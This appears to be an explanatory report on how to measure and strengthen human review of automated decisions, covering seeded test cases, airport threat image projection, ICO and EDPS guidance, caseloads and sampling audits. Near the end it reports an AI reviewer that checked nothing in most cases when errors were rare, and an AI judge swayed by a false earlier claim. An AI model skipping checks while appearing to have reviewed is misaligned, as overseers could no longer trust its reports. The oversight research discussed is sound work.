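Overall agreement between the first reviewer and a blind second reviewer is a weak measure, even if the second is always right, because a rubber stamp scores almost as well as a useful reviewer, as with moderators' quality scores. It is more informative to check what the first reviewer did in the cases where the second disagrees with the machine. But if the machine errs in 2% of cases and the second reviewer independently errs in 5%, they will disagree about 68 times in 1,000, and 49 of those disagreements will be the second reviewer's mistakes, so someone else has to settle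 them. Blind review of a sample of real cases is still worthwhile because it lets the deployer estimate the machine's error rate, and a low override rate means little without that estimate.

### Seeded test cases

Seeded cases measure the detection rate directly, because the deployer knows which outputs are wrong. A precise estimate requires a fairly large number of them. If a reviewer catches 25 of 50 seeded errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 37% to 63%. If she catches 200 of 400, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%.

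The deployer also needs to know how often a reviewer objects to correct outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a signal detection task, in which people look for signs of a problem and interpret them partly according to how bad they think the consequences of errors and interventions are. A nervous reviewer can raise her detection rate by objecting to everything doubtful, but she will also object to more correct outputs.

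In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system that scores teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If they had overridden the AI every time they disagreed, they would have improved the results only if it erred in more than about 18% of cases. But they rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often recognised that the AI was wrong. A deployer should therefore count the errors that reviewers correct, not the ones they express doubts about.

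The result of a seeded test also depends on which errors the deployer plants. The EduPanel experts caught 29% of errors that were two points off, but 55% of those that were four points off. A lender that planted only absurd refusals would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch, so it should plant copies of mistakes its model has made.

Seeding also makes errors more common, which can make them easier to find (the prevalence effect). If the machine errs in 0.1% of cases and the deployer seeds errors into another 1%, errors become about 11 times as frequent. The measured detection rate may then be higher than the rate for real errors in an unseeded queue.

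Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. Reviewers who lose pay for each missed test, for example, have a strong reason to learn to recognize the tests.

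### False threats in airport X-rays

Airport security already uses seeded tests on a large scale. Baggage screeners look for bombs, guns and knives that hardly ever appear, so many airports use software that projects a stored X-ray image of a weapon onto the image of a passenger's bag (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The screener immediately learns whether she spotted it. Many countries require the system, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too much.

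The evidence that threat image projection (inserting fake threats into X-ray scans) improves detection is thinner than its wide use suggests. The EDPS says it prevents complacency and encourages constant attention, but gives no figure for the effect. Laboratory work on rare targets offers some support, since bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. If a screener learns to spot the odd edges of a pasted-in gun, her score is a poor measure of how well she would detect a real one.

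Test cases are harder to insert into other reviewers' queues. A projected image of a gun delays a passenger by a few seconds, but a test mammogram must be removed from the system before anyone calls a patient. Evans and colleagues showed that this is possible by adding old mammograms to a hospital's normal work. In moderation, a platform could reuse old posts with a settled verdict and reverse the machine's label. Credit may be the most awkward area to test, because a thorough analyst who calls a fictitious applicant to ask about a pay slip will discover the test.

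The ICO's guidance for technical and compliance staff, *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional check. On the same page, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides with reasons, make sure reviewers are independent and give them manageable caseloads.

### What regulators recommend

The ICO updated its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that a reviewer should assess every decision while it can still change, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. It also says that the organisation should record the reviewer's part in each decision. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the final guidance as forthcoming on 13 November.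 Its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The EDPS paper is not legal guidance, but it covers working conditions and interface design in more detail. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override and the right intentions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the framework does not empirically validate a universal test. The EDPS calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight works. Researchers have tested some of the EDPS's recommendations, with mixed results.

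### Answering before seeing the machine's output

The EDPS says that having reviewers record their own judgement first can reduce automation bias, and it wants auditors to check whether this would help. This is probably the best-tested remedy, but the results conflict. In one-off decisions, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), techniques of this kind have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three of them failed in an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Answering first helped in Green and Chen's loan experiment but not in the heart-sound trial.

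Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the machine's assessment may help more when many of them would otherwise accept its mistakes. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged how likely defendants were to be guilty, some before and some after seeing an AI's assessment. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the incorrect assessment, so any remedy had little room to help.

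Requiring reviewers to answer before they see the machine's answer can also backfire. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can take up scarce time, become a formality or make people stick to a mistaken first view. But even if first answers don't improve decisions, they show how often reviewers gave up a right answer after seeing the machine's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that forming an independent view may also help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes longer. A deployer could require first answers on a random tenth of cases and get most of the information in a fraction of the time.

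### Reasons, caseloads and uncertainty

If reviewers had to give reasons for approvals as well as overrides, they would no longer have an incentive to agree just because it takes less work, but they could fill the records with stock phrases. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking reviewers questions such as what assumption an approval depends on, but they do not measure whether this catches more errors.

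A better requirement might be for reviewers to cite a fact the machine did not use. This would fit the ICO's older advice, described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), that reviewers should have information the system does not consider. In recruitment, for instance, software could count a candidate's years of experience while a person assesses skills that an application form doesn't capture.

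Both regulators recommend giving reviewers enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) also recommends limiting the number of cases entering the queue, arguing that review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but simple arithmetic supports it. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses.

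A review system is also safer if it leaves a case undecided when the reviewer runs out of time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) simulated the work of court staff who check whether cases meet the legal requirements for a judgment. Participants had ten minutes per case, and the software marked any requirement they had not finished checking as satisfied, which in a real court would turn an overloaded reviewer into a rubber stamp.

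The EDPS also recommends confidence scores and explanations, but warns that explanations can increase overreliance. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from software, and chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. So an explanation that points an analyst to the exact line of a bank statement may help her, while a list of weighted factors she cannot verify may just sound convincing. There is less evidence that confidence scores help. The knee study used them but had no comparison group without them.

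### Feedback and the freedom to disagree

The EDPS says that trainees should see examples of the system failing, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. But examples alone may not be enough, since they did not stop the AI from misleading clinicians in the knee study. Continuing feedback on seeded cases would at least show reviewers which kinds of error they keep missing.

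Other improvements to a review don't help if managers punish reviewers for disagreeing with the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, many employees processed notices without a proper review because internal targets rewarded volume.

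These cases show how an employer can defeat a review, but they don't measure how much protecting reviewers would improve it. Protected reviewers also wouldn't necessarily side with the person affected. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from an AI without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first.

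### Auditing samples instead of reviewing every case

A deployer could also have its reviewers audit a sample of decisions to look for faults in the system. Suppose a machine makes 100,000 decisions a year and 2% are wrong. Reviewing every case for ten minutes would take about 16,700 hours. If reviewers caught half of the errors and wrongly overrode 0.5% of the correct decisions, they would correct 1,000 errors and introduce 490. Auditing a random sample of 1,000 decisions at the same pace would take about 167 hours and find about 20 errors, if the auditors missed none. Correcting those 20 would help very few people directly, but if one faulty rule causes half of all the errors, the auditors may find it, and repairing it would prevent about 1,000 errors in the next 100,000 decisions.

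*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Green's institutional oversight relies more on the second. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to notice a malfunction, because they can monitor changes across many patients.

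The EDPS lists two main weaknesses of sampling. It usually finds errors after they have done harm, and it doesn't help people whose cases fall outside the sample. The EDPS suggests sampling across different groups of people and checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Targeting likely errors can make an audit much more efficient. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of decisions that an auditing method ranked as most biased revealed 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewing a random 5%. But a ranking like this finds only the kind of error it is designed to detect, so an auditor still needs to review some random cases.

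*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food aid payments, shows that looking beyond the flagged cases can help more than reviewing those cases perfectly. When reviewers checked only AI-flagged cases and corrected 60% of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions met the target. Raising that rate to 100% increased the number to 21. Keeping the rate at 60% but adding ordinary review, which could find errors the AI had not flagged, increased the number to 24.

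Audits can't replace a review that a person asks for. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that spot checks do not satisfy the right to human intervention, because the person affected must be able to start the process and offer new evidence. For example, finding that a lending model is right 98% of the time does not help an applicant whose file contains someone else's debt.

Each method also finds errors that the other would miss, so a deployer needs both. The ICO tells organisations to monitor the results of requested reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. Audits can find errors that nobody contests, such as loans the model should have refused or removals that users never noticed.

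### Software that helps the reviewer

Reviewers often spend much of their time finding the right document. The court staff in the default judgment study typically have about four minutes per case, so software that found the relevant page could leave them more time to think about the case. Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks of facts that need no judgement, such as whether two dates match. Colorado's rules, by contrast, bar automated decision-making software from assisting in a requested review.

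The main argument for a ban is that a second program may repeat the first one's mistake or steer the reviewer back to its answer. Research on AI reviewers gives some reason for concern. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Telling the judge to ignore earlier information was an imperfect fix, because preventing such changes can also prevent helpful corrections.

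AI reviewers can also skip checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed financial drafts with planted errors and could look up the original figures. When it knew that only 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. With nine lookups, it caught every planted error. Neither experiment tested people, but both are relevant to whether an assistant that reports "no problems found" has checked.

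A complete ban on software assistants for reviewers seems too broad, because searching a file is different from recommending an outcome. A program can open the original bank statement at the right page and leave the judgement to the analyst. But if it summarises the file, it filters what she sees, even if it recommends nothing. The deployer could measure this effect by adding test cases in which the assistant omits a decisive document, then comparing how often reviewers notice the error in the automated decision with and without the assistant. If they catch fewer errors with it, the time it saves doesn't justify using it.
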